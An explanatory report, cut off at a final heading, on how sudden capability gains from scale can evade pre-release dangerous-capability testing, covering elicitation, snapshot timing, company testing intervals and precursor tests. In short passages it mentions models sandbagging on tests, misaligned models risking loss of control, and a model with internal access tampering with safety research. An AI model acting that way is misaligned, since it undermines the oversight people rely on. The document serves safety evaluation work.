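# Why sudden capability gains from scale surprise AI safety testers mainly through missed or mistimed tests

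## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software flaws or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The tests matter because developers cannot predict everything a new model will be able to do, and a larger model sometimes has an ability that its smaller predecessor lacked. A developer might therefore test a model, find nothing alarming, release it, and learn months later that it had a dangerous ability all along.

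One reply to the worry is that training comes before testing. A model tested after a large training run already has any new ability the run gave it, even if nobody expected that ability. A sudden gain therefore goes undetected only if people tested too early, tested the wrong things or did not test at all. The reply does not cover every surprise, because people can also find a better way of using a model after the tests are over.

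### Training, weights and scale

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a network of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, either by fine-tuning (more training on chosen examples) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers save copies of the weights, called snapshots, along the way. The finished model is the exact version that the developer will release, after all post-training. Developers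 usually wrap it in other software, including scaffolding, which is code that lets the model plan over many steps and use tools such as a web browser.

Scaling means training models with more computation, more data and more weights. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that a model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting text, falls along a straight line when plotted against training computation on logarithmic axes. The relationship is L = aC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Every tenfold increase in C divides the loss by the same factor, 10^α. A developer can use such a scaling law to forecast a model's loss before training it.

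Particular abilities do not follow such a line. Ganguli and colleagues compare them to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. In their plainest example, versions of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got 80% right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, performance stays near the level of guessing until some threshold and then climbs, so nobody could have foreseen the ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds this definition the most common in academic work. A scale-driven jump is a sharp gain of this sort between one model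 and a successor trained with more compute or data.

The gains may look sudden partly because of how the tasks are scored. Wei and colleagues themselves found that on six tasks the loss of small models was already improving while their scores stayed near chance, because the scoring gave no credit for nearly right answers. Researchers dispute how much of emergence this explains. The answer matters a good deal to forecasters but much less to people testing a finished model, who need to know what it can do now.

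### Testing as a condition of release

Evaluate-then-deploy is the policy of testing a model for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide whether and how to release it. Ordinary manufacturers do the same. A company that makes child car seats crash-tests the finished design and sells the seat only if the harness holds. If the harness tears, the company strengthens it and tests again, or drops the product. The test can reveal this weakness even if nobody at the company predicted it.

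*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a range of outcomes for AI models, from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

A model's score depends heavily on how testers elicit its abilities, which makes the result hard to interpret. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models itself, sets the aim of measuring models at the upper limit of their abilities. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends an approximation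 that takes less work. Testers first try some basic elicitation, then look at the remaining failures and judge whether more work would easily fix them. This lets them estimate what the model could do with moderate further effort, without making all of that effort.

An elicitation gap is the shortfall between the performance testers get from a model and the best performance they could get from it. A statement such as "the model cannot do this" is therefore incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't explain how those abilities were elicited.

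### The argument in four steps

A post-evaluation surprise is an ability that people discover after the tests meant to find it.

1. When a model gains an ability in training, the ability lies in its weights.
2. The finished model has those weights, and has them on the day of the test.
3. A suitable test of the finished model can therefore reveal the ability.
4. So if the ability comes to light only later, the testers examined too early a version, or set the wrong tasks, or nobody ran the test.

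The closest published statement of this argument is in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that sufficiently thorough evaluations could detect even dangerous abilities that appear suddenly, and that the developer could then add protections or decline to deploy. They claim this only in principle, and only for misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out the model's full abilities.

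Step 3 needs a standard for "suitable" that testers can try to meet without already knowing what the model can do. If a suitable test just means one that finds whatever is there, the argument is true but no help to someone planning tests, since any surprise would prove after the fact that the test was unsuitable. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart's standard is that the evaluators must be better than potential attackers at finding and exploiting the model's dangerous abilities. That is demanding, but a test team can at least compare its own skills, tools and access with those of the attackers it has in mind.

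Given such a standard, the list in step 4 is complete only if elicitation was good enough. Testers can examine the right version on the right tasks and still get a poor performance because they lack a technique that someone else later finds. A model might also sandbag, which means performing below its real level during a test.

This leaves a narrower claim, that tests can miss a sudden jump from scale only in the ways they could already miss gradual improvement. A sudden jump can still make those failures more likely. Testers are less likely to set a task for an ability they don't expect, and if abilities can arrive abruptly, a clean result on a half-trained snapshot is weaker evidence about the finished model.

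### Unpredicted and undetected

An ability is unpredicted if nobody foresaw before training that the model would have it, and undetected if the people who tested the trained model did not find it. People often call both "surprise", but the argument depends on distinguishing them.

Wei and colleagues describe a case in which a test detected an ability that researchers had not predicted. The test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When shown a single example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of the same broad design as GPT-3, to 540 billion weights, and it scored well above chance, contrary to what the architectural explanation had suggested.

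An ability can go undetected even when it is easy to predict. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities. Anyone familiar with GPT-3 could have predicted this, but a test confined to fantasy stories would have missed it.

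The research on emergence is better evidence about how well people predict a model's abilities than about how well tests detect them. The graphs that Wei and colleagues collected include only abilities that somebody had set a task for and scored. They therefore show many failures to predict abilities, but cannot show how often tests miss them. Ganguli and colleagues think that even after training, a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of what it can do.

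Forecasting is improving, within limits. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when an ability will appear in a particular training run, based on a warning sign that comes about 84% of the way to that point. The method works for abilities with a known precursor, such as induction heads, small circuits inside a model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Leading laboratories also train each large model only once, so they have no comparison runs in which they deliberately blocked the ability. The same difficulty affects precursor tests, which look for an easier ability that testers expect to see before the dangerous one. If the four-step argument holds, a developer can tolerate poor forecasts as long as the tests of the finished model are good, unless it relies on those forecasts to decide when to test.

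### When the new thing is the technique

A new elicitation technique can improve an already tested model's performance without changing its weights. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. The CyberSecEval 2 benchmark included buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. Project Naptime then put the same model inside new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

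In one sense, GPT-4 Turbo had the ability from the start. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument hold for it as they do for any model, and the problem is in step 3, because the original testers did not have the scaffolding. But it would be odd to attribute the ability entirely to the weights. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose overall abilities vary with the tools she has. Some of what a model can do with a search engine or a code debugger depends on the tool, and testers cannot include a tool that nobody has built yet.

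Gains of this kind can be as large as those from a good deal of scaling. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the two using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C uses a technique to reach a score that would have taken an estimated C′ of training computation without it, the gain is C′/C. Showing a model a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark, and asking it to reason step by step gave more than 9 on many benchmarks. Neither required further training. The researchers took their figures from other people's experiments and have limited confidence in each one. They warn that such a gain usually applies to one kind of task, whereas extra training computation helps more broadly.

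The survey also includes techniques that alter the weights, which the argument treats separately. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, needed extra training equal to only about 0.1% of the original computation, but the result is strictly a new model. If a customer fine-tunes a released model and it gains a dangerous ability, the failure is at step 2, because nobody tested the weights now in use. Step 2 still holds if the customer only writes a cleverer prompt, and the failure is then at step 3.

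Both can happen well after release. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study of elicitation methods, notes numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after the developer released them. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which a developer introduces protections at a lower level of ability than the one it considers hazardous. This safety margin between the measured score and the dangerous level allows for improvements that the testers could not try.

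### Where the distinction comes from

The argument rests on older ideas. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues discussed abilities that appear abruptly with scale and, under a separate heading, abilities that stay unknown until someone supplies the right input. A year later, Anderljung and colleagues brought these together in what they named the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, which is that dangerous abilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after deployment. They include in it sudden gains from scale, the near impossibility of testing a model on every task it might be good at, and improvements people make after release, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools.

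The grouping suits their purpose, which was to explain why governments might need to regulate the most capable models. An unknown dangerous ability in a released model is a problem for a regulator however it arose. People planning tests also need to know how it arose, because the remedy depends on it. More thorough testing before release can catch an ability that came from scale, but it may do nothing about a technique invented after release. Anderljung and colleagues account for this by calling for developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a released model turns up.

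*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (April 2025), assumes that general AI abilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, so that a developer can prepare for what is coming. It adds that many academic studies of elicitation change a model's scale while keeping its scaffolding fixed, and that a study that improved both might find larger jumps. The paper notes that a laboratory chooses when to use a new elicitation method internally, so it can test first. But if somebody outside the laboratory discovered a method that worked through an API, the interface by which customers send requests to a model, and that substantially improved models already in use, users would suddenly and widely have abilities that had never passed safety testing.

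Shah and colleagues present this as a possibility and cite no examples. The Naptime result makes it easy to believe, at least for one narrow skill. AISI already treats outside advances, such as a new framework for building AI agents, as a reason to retest a model.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

Even for abilities that come from training alone, the four steps rely on premises that a developer can break. One is that the weights stay fixed, so that the version tested is the version people use. A test of a snapshot, or of a model before its last round of post-training, does not meet this condition. Some developers test during training at intervals of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), but even the last of these tests does not cover the finished model. Bengio and colleagues describe developers also updating systems after release, often by continual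 fine-tuning, and the earlier tests do not cover the updated weights.

The test must also come before exposure, the point at which the model is in a position to do harm. That point often comes before public release, because the company that built the model may already be using it internally, or a thief may take the weights before testing is finished. Barnett and Thiergart therefore do not extend their claim about thorough tests to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Training a powerful misaligned model or using it internally could lead to a loss of control, and testing it afterwards would be too late.

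The tests must also cover adequate tasks. A coverage gap is a relevant task or setting that the tests leave out, and tests of general-purpose models will always have some. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) finds that developers generally build their tests from prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for probing extreme cases but are a poor sample of ordinary use. To bring testing closer to ordinary use, the study replays a representative set of real conversations using the new model. This method could still miss an ability that no past user had reason to ask for.

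Finally, somebody has to run the tests and act on the results. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues, most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

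## Timing tests during training and on the finished model

Testers can examine a snapshot of the model during training or wait for the finished model. If a snapshot scores near a dangerous level, the developer can slow training, tighten security or start building safeguards before the model gets any stronger. But only a test of the finished model measures the weights that the developer is about to release, so the decision to release should rest on that test.

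A developer that tests only snapshots taken during training may release a model stronger than any it has measured. Testing only the finished model avoids this problem, but the results come late, when staff may already be using the model or a thief may have taken it.

### An early warning from a model in development

OpenAI gave a public example in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for severe dangers and defines two levels, High and Critical, in each area. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model opens new ones. In computer security, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

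Early that August, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the Astra results and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September 1, it had concluded from further tests that Astra did reach the Critical level, according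 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI acted on the August result even though it was provisional. This is reasonable during development, since a missed alarm may do much more harm than the delay caused by a false one. By acting on the early tests instead of waiting for certainty, the company gained 25 days of stricter precautions. Still, this is one case, described by the developer itself, in an area it was already watching, so it cannot show how often such tests fail to raise an alarm when they should.

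### Why a snapshot result goes out of date

Post-training is the main reason a test run during training can miss what the finished model can do. A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then teach it to follow instructions, use tools and keep working on a long problem. A snapshot from before those stages may fail a task because it doesn't stick to the question or can't operate a command line, even though it has most of the knowledge the task needs. Once post-training fixes that problem, the score can rise a lot.

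A model's abilities can rise without much additional computation. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed, and that it could therefore release better models more often. A developer that schedules its tests by computation alone may treat the last stretch of training as minor even though the model has gained a lot of ability.

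Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out public commitments on catastrophic risk in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023). It warned that a model tested in the middle of training may look weak because slow or expensive fine-tuning has not been done yet, and because performance may not rise in proportion to computation during a run. This is partly because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss further. A snapshot from the middle of a long run can therefore do worse than a model whose developer planned to stop at that point. Anthropic proposed fine-tuning the snapshot before testing it, and said that at higher levels of danger it might do the full fine-tuning, which costs more but brings the test closer to the finished model.

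Post-training can also lower a model's test score. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question scores zero on it even if it could have answered. Users who get around the refusals can still use the ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, which may require making a separate variant of the model. The variant's weights differ slightly from the released ones, but this is a sensible exception to the rule that testers should examine exactly what the developer will release, because it makes the test more likely to find an ability. A snapshot from before refusal training is a poor substitute because it also lacks whatever the later training added.

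### The comparison that would justify relying on a snapshot

Testing a finished model thoroughly takes time, so a developer may want to reuse the results from a late snapshot. It could defend this if it knew how much its post-training usually adds. To measure that, it could test several earlier models against snapshots of each from the same late stage of training, using the same tasks and elicitation. For each model, the difference between the two scores is the gain from the later training.

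Suppose the developer treats a score of 40% as dangerous and a new snapshot scores 20%. If four earlier models gained 3, 4, 5 and 6 points after that stage, the finished model will probably score near 25%, and the snapshot result is informative. If they gained 2, 5, 9 and 21 points, a finished model at 41% would not be unusual, even though the average gain would put it at about 29%, which looks safe. Testers should plan around the largest gain, and because it comes from only four models, the next model could exceed it.

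The comparison also assumes that the new model gets roughly the same post-training as the old ones. The earlier differences are a poor guide if developers use a new reinforcement learning method, or ten times as much of the existing one. The comparison works badly for the abilities this report covers. If every earlier model scored zero both before and after post-training, the recorded gains are all zero, which does little to predict the gain for a model that may be about to acquire the ability.

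A compromise that requires less testing is to use the snapshot to predict the finished model's score on a small set of tasks, then run those tasks on the finished model. A close match gives some support to the rest of the snapshot results, but after a large miss, testers have to run the full set of tests again. The small set should include tasks that the snapshot failed, because a task it already passes can't show a gain.

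### The intervals that companies have set

A developer that tests during training has to decide how often to test. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run, and also every three months. Effective compute counts both computation and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both is a fourfold increase. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which can arrive without new pretraining.

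Anthropic paired the interval with a safety margin, also measured in effective compute. It aimed to set its alarms to go off at one-sixth of the level it was worried about. Suppose the alarm corresponds to 100 units of effective compute and the dangerous level to 600. A model tested at 99 units passes, and training continues to the next test at 396 units. The alarm goes off late, but effective compute would still have to reach about 1.5 times its current level to become dangerous. The margin had to be larger than the interval for this to work, and the excess let training continue while the tests were running.

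If a test set off an alarm, Anthropic would pause training unless it already had the security measures for the next level of risk. Its policy also covered a jump straight past the margin. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Under the policy, greater danger might also call for a test at every twofold increase.

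*Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* describes a rule under which testers examined a model once it had reached four times the compute of the last one they had tested, in mid-training if necessary, and re-tested the company's most capable model every three months. A review of the policy's first year, on a page that Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date, lists where practice fell short. The company finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, having used the extra time to improve its elicitation. In one domain, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not give a confident prediction of that kind. In 2024 it judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

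In October 2024 Anthropic changed the rule to require a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. It said that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced the fixed sixfold margin with informal forecasts by testers of how far scores might rise before the next round.

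The new policy defined effective compute by performance. If a model does as well on a weighted set of tasks as the baseline would have done with four times the training, its effective compute has risen fourfold. This measure includes gains from better algorithms and data without separate estimates of each, but a weighted average can hide a jump in one ability. If a model improves enormously on 2% of the tasks and slightly on the rest, the average barely moves, and the rule may not require a full test.

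Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept these intervals and included a more modest use for snapshots. If a finished model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would compare any model in pretraining with the finished one, and pause the run if the new model had reached the same level of effective compute. Testers would then only have to judge whether one model is as capable as another, which is easier than measuring how dangerous either one is.

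The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, drops the compute interval. It took effect in July 2026, after a complete rewrite that February. The policy commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and other evidence for all its publicly released models and some of the models it uses only internally. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of that model. If an internal model poses much greater risks of certain kinds, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this.

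Under these rules, Anthropic can test snapshots as often as it likes, but it no longer promises a test after any particular amount of training. An interval set in months also allows more change when progress speeds up. In an illustrative baseline in a footnote, Anthropic has effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months, which is within the old fourfold interval. At twice that pace, a scenario also in the footnote, it would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, exceeding both the old interval and the old margin. The rule about significantly more capable models may catch such a gain sooner, but only if somebody has already measured the model well enough to recognise it.

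Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests before every covered deployment and adds slower studies, such as work with outside experts, if the results warrant them. Covered deployments include each new frontier model planned for release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if they are only used inside the company), and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI tests a model during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Early warning therefore depends on a forecast, which is most likely to be wrong when capabilities jump suddenly.

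OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require a check during training whether or not anyone had forecast trouble. The paper offers a statement of intent and some early guidelines, but sets no numerical interval for these checks.

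In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the 2025 versions, it dropped these intervals in favor of regular testing and an alert threshold, a score set low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If models improve too fast for the margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. This approach uses the same logic as Anthropic's 2023 rule but doesn't fix the size of the testing interval or the margin.

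| Rule | After a set amount of training | After a set time | Other triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, including mid-run | Every 3 months | |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x since the last full assessment | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Discretion of the responsible officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable release, or a much riskier internal model |
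| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | None | Every covered deployment, and a point during development if forecasts warrant it |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | "Regularly" | An exceptional increase in ability |

The companies gave up fixed numbers partly because they could not justify them. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a margin should be. That is true, but even a somewhat arbitrary number is useful if outsiders can check it, and they cannot easily check whether a company has tested "regularly".

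### How much can change between two tests

A simple model shows why no single interval suits every ability. Suppose that accuracy on a task follows a logistic curve, which is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀C − m)))

Here p is accuracy, C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀C at which accuracy reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. Multiplying compute by r adds k × log₁₀r to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

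A snapshot that scores 10% has log-odds of ln(1/9), or about −2.20. Quadrupling compute adds about 0.60 to its log₁₀. With k = 2, this raises the log-odds by 1.20 to −0.99, an accuracy of 27%. With k = 4, they rise to 0.21, or 55%, and with k = 8, to 2.62, or 93%. The last column of the table below gives the score at which an alarm must go off to leave a sixfold margin before the model reaches 50%.

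| Steepness (k) | Accuracy after 2x compute, from 10% | Accuracy after 4x compute, from 10% | Accuracy 6x before the model reaches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 17% | 27% | 17% |
| 4 | 27% | 55% | 4% |
| 8 | 55% | 93% | 0.2% |

Models with the same score on one test can end up either weak or close to mastering the task after compute grows fourfold. Testing at every doubling of compute helps but does not solve the problem, since accuracy on the steep curve (k = 8) still rises from 10% to 55% between two tests. To limit that rise to the 17 points that the gentle curve (k = 2) gains over a fourfold step, testers would have to test each time compute grew by a factor of about 1.4. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, that means about 14 tests, instead of 4 with fourfold steps.

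A safety margin is also hard to apply when the curve is steep. For the steepest curve, the alarm has to go off at an accuracy of 0.2%, and a hundred attempts at such tasks would give testers only about an 18% chance of seeing even one success. For k = 4, the alarm score is about 4%, and a hundred attempts would almost certainly produce a success. Testers who want a wide margin before a sudden ability therefore need many attempts or a scoring method that gives partial credit.

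The result of testing the finished model doesn't depend on k. If the model has reached 93%, a good test will give a score near 93%, however abruptly the model got there. Steepness determines how much warning the developer gets, and it affects the final result only if testers use a snapshot's score in place of the finished model's. The example assumes that elicitation is equally good at every point and that the tasks include the relevant ability. Real testers can't take either for granted.

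Accuracy on real tasks can rise about this steeply, as the three-digit addition results described earlier suggest. OpenAI trained all those versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the largest used roughly 29 times the compute of a version with 6 billion weights. A logistic curve that went from 1% to 80% over that range would have a k of about 4. The actual rise might have been steeper for part of that range.

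### How large the jumps have been

Shah and colleagues assume that general abilities grow fairly smoothly, and part of the evidence they review is Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), which used the results of smaller models to predict scores at ten times the compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a collection of difficult tasks, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. Averaging cancels out many of the surprises, but someone testing for a particular danger cares about an individual ability, and with an error of 18 points a model could easily cross a threshold it was predicted to stay below.

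Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got better results by summarising about a hundred public models with a few measures of general ability, taken from their scores on standard benchmarks. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves when plotted against these measures, and the researchers could predict stronger models' performance from that of weaker ones. A developer could use this method to decide when to test more often, but it works only if researchers already have a task for the ability and weaker models show some signal on it.

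Although improvement was generally smooth, Shah and colleagues' review also found two jumps that covered almost the whole range of the score. Researchers cannot estimate from two cases how often such jumps happen, because nobody knows how many abilities they would have to check for a fair count. But the cases do show that a test schedule built only for gradual improvement will sometimes fail. Most abilities may improve roughly along the gentle curves in the worked example, but testers cannot know in advance which ones won't.

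Scoring explains part of the apparent suddenness. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that researchers often create a jump by choosing an all-or-nothing measure. Suppose an answer has five symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵, so as p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, its improvement looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on one large benchmark appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit.

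Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, replied that the strict measure is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no use to them. Similarly, a computer attack that almost works is no use to an attacker. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also found that on some tasks, even with continuous measures, performance stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold. The choice of measure therefore accounts for many sharp curves but not all.

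The two sides of this dispute are easy to reconcile when planning tests, because each scoring method suits a different stage. Partial credit is better for snapshots taken during training, since it can reveal progress before the model completes a single task. A tester who uses only strict scores at that stage loses much of the warning that the snapshots could have given. Once the model is finished, strict scoring is better because it is closer to what an attacker could achieve.

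The warning sign in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, comes from work on small models, and nobody has shown that it appears with the same lead in a frontier run. Even if it did, the lead would be short, since the ability would appear after training grew by a factor of only about 1.2. If developers tested at every fourfold increase in training, and the gap between sign and ability was equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, a test would land inside the gap about one time in eight. A warning sign like this is useful only to a developer that checks for it almost continuously, which is feasible if the check is automatic and takes little compute.

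### Testing for an easier ability first

Precursor tests can, in principle, give testers more warning, because testers can treat success at the easier ability as a reason to test more closely. Anthropic's 2023 policy included an example. The danger was a model that could copy itself, acquire money and computing power, and survive in the real world without help. The precursor test was a set of shorter tasks that a human specialist could finish in roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected a 10% success rate to be easy to improve. Passing half the tasks counted as a warning.

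Precursor tests are most useful for ruling out a danger. A model that can't finish an afternoon's work can hardly run a long project alone, provided that the testers have elicited its abilities well. Anthropic used this reasoning again in 2025. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, the company would consider that enough to rule out two more dangerous levels of automated AI research. Once a model could do such tasks, the company would start testing for those levels directly.

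The reasoning depends on a link between the easier ability and the dangerous one, which may not hold. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations, including precursor tests, can reliably forecast future models' abilities. Testers may choose a precursor that humans need but a model doesn't. A person normally learns to write small programs before finding flaws in large ones, but a model trained on many published flaws might learn in a different order. Weak elicitation can also spoil the test, because testers can't distinguish a precursor they failed to elicit from one the model lacks.

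The precursor ability may also appear too soon before the dangerous one. If both appear between one test and the next, the precursor test gives no warning, even though the model acquired them in the expected order. This is the same problem as the steep curve in the worked example, and the remedy is again to test more often or to choose a precursor that appears much earlier. But an earlier precursor causes more false alarms.

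Anthropic's experience shows the problem with a precursor that comes too early. In 2024 it stopped treating its self-replication tests as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made them a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that abilities at the level it first chose would not require those safeguards. That seems the right role for a precursor test, since a pass helps testers decide where to look next. A developer that imposes burdensome restrictions after every pass will be under pressure to stop running the test.

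Testing the finished model for the dangerous ability itself avoids all of these failures. Testers who set the dangerous task don't need to have identified the right precursor. They still have to rely on precursors when a direct test would be too dangerous or take too long, and the release decision is then open to the same failures.

### Underestimating the danger and noticing it late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of a testing programme and simulated how it might fail. They distinguish biased estimates, where testers measure less danger than there is, from lag, where testers notice that a model has crossed a threshold only some time afterwards. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how abilities will develop and to competition between AI companies. The simulations illustrate how these failures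 arise but do not measure how common either is.

The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies, and which one matters more depends partly on how the capability improves over time. Suppose a model's true score on a dangerous task rises by 5 points a month and the threshold is 50%. If weak elicitation always lowers the measured score by 10 points, that score crosses the threshold two months late, even with daily tests. Testing every three months can add nearly three more months. In this case, better elicitation would reduce the delay about as much as more frequent testing.

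Now suppose the score jumps from 10% to 93% in a single training step. The same weak elicitation gives 83%, still far above the threshold, so the first test after the jump will raise the alarm. The 10-point bias has almost no effect on the delay, which depends almost entirely on when that test takes place. A large jump is therefore easier to detect than a slow rise, provided somebody tests the right ability after it happens. If elicitation fails completely, so that the model scores near zero whatever it can really do, no testing schedule will help.

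When effort is limited, frequent automated tests with partial credit suit the training period, when the aim is to notice that something has changed and rough results are enough. Slower work with specialists, good tools and fine-tuning belongs mostly on the finished model, where an underestimate would directly affect the release decision. If a snapshot's results are worrying, some of that slower work should happen earlier, as it did with Astra. If the developer changes the weights after the final tests, even in a short round of fine-tuning, the version tested was effectively a snapshot, and testers need at least to repeat the tasks on which it came closest to the dangerous level.

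## Testing before a model is used inside the company

Testing a finished model before release can protect the public, but not anyone the model could harm sooner. Models run code and use tools during training, and staff often work with a new model well before customers do. The tests carry a risk too, because measuring how well a model can attack computers involves giving it attack problems and switching off the safeguards that would normally block them. If training has given the model an unexpected ability, it could do harm at any of these stages, before even a good pre-release test could detect that ability.

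This objection weakens evaluate-then-deploy more than the four-step argument. The policy works only if the danger starts at release. If the danger starts earlier, a test before release can find the ability and still come too late.

When a danger begins depends on who has to be involved. A novice who wants help making a biological weapon needs access to the model, so that danger begins roughly at release unless somebody steals the weights. A model that can break into computers may need only a network connection and a task that a break-in would help it finish. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers another danger that needs no outsider. A model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. If it did this during internal use, it could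 make tests of its successors unreliable.

### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

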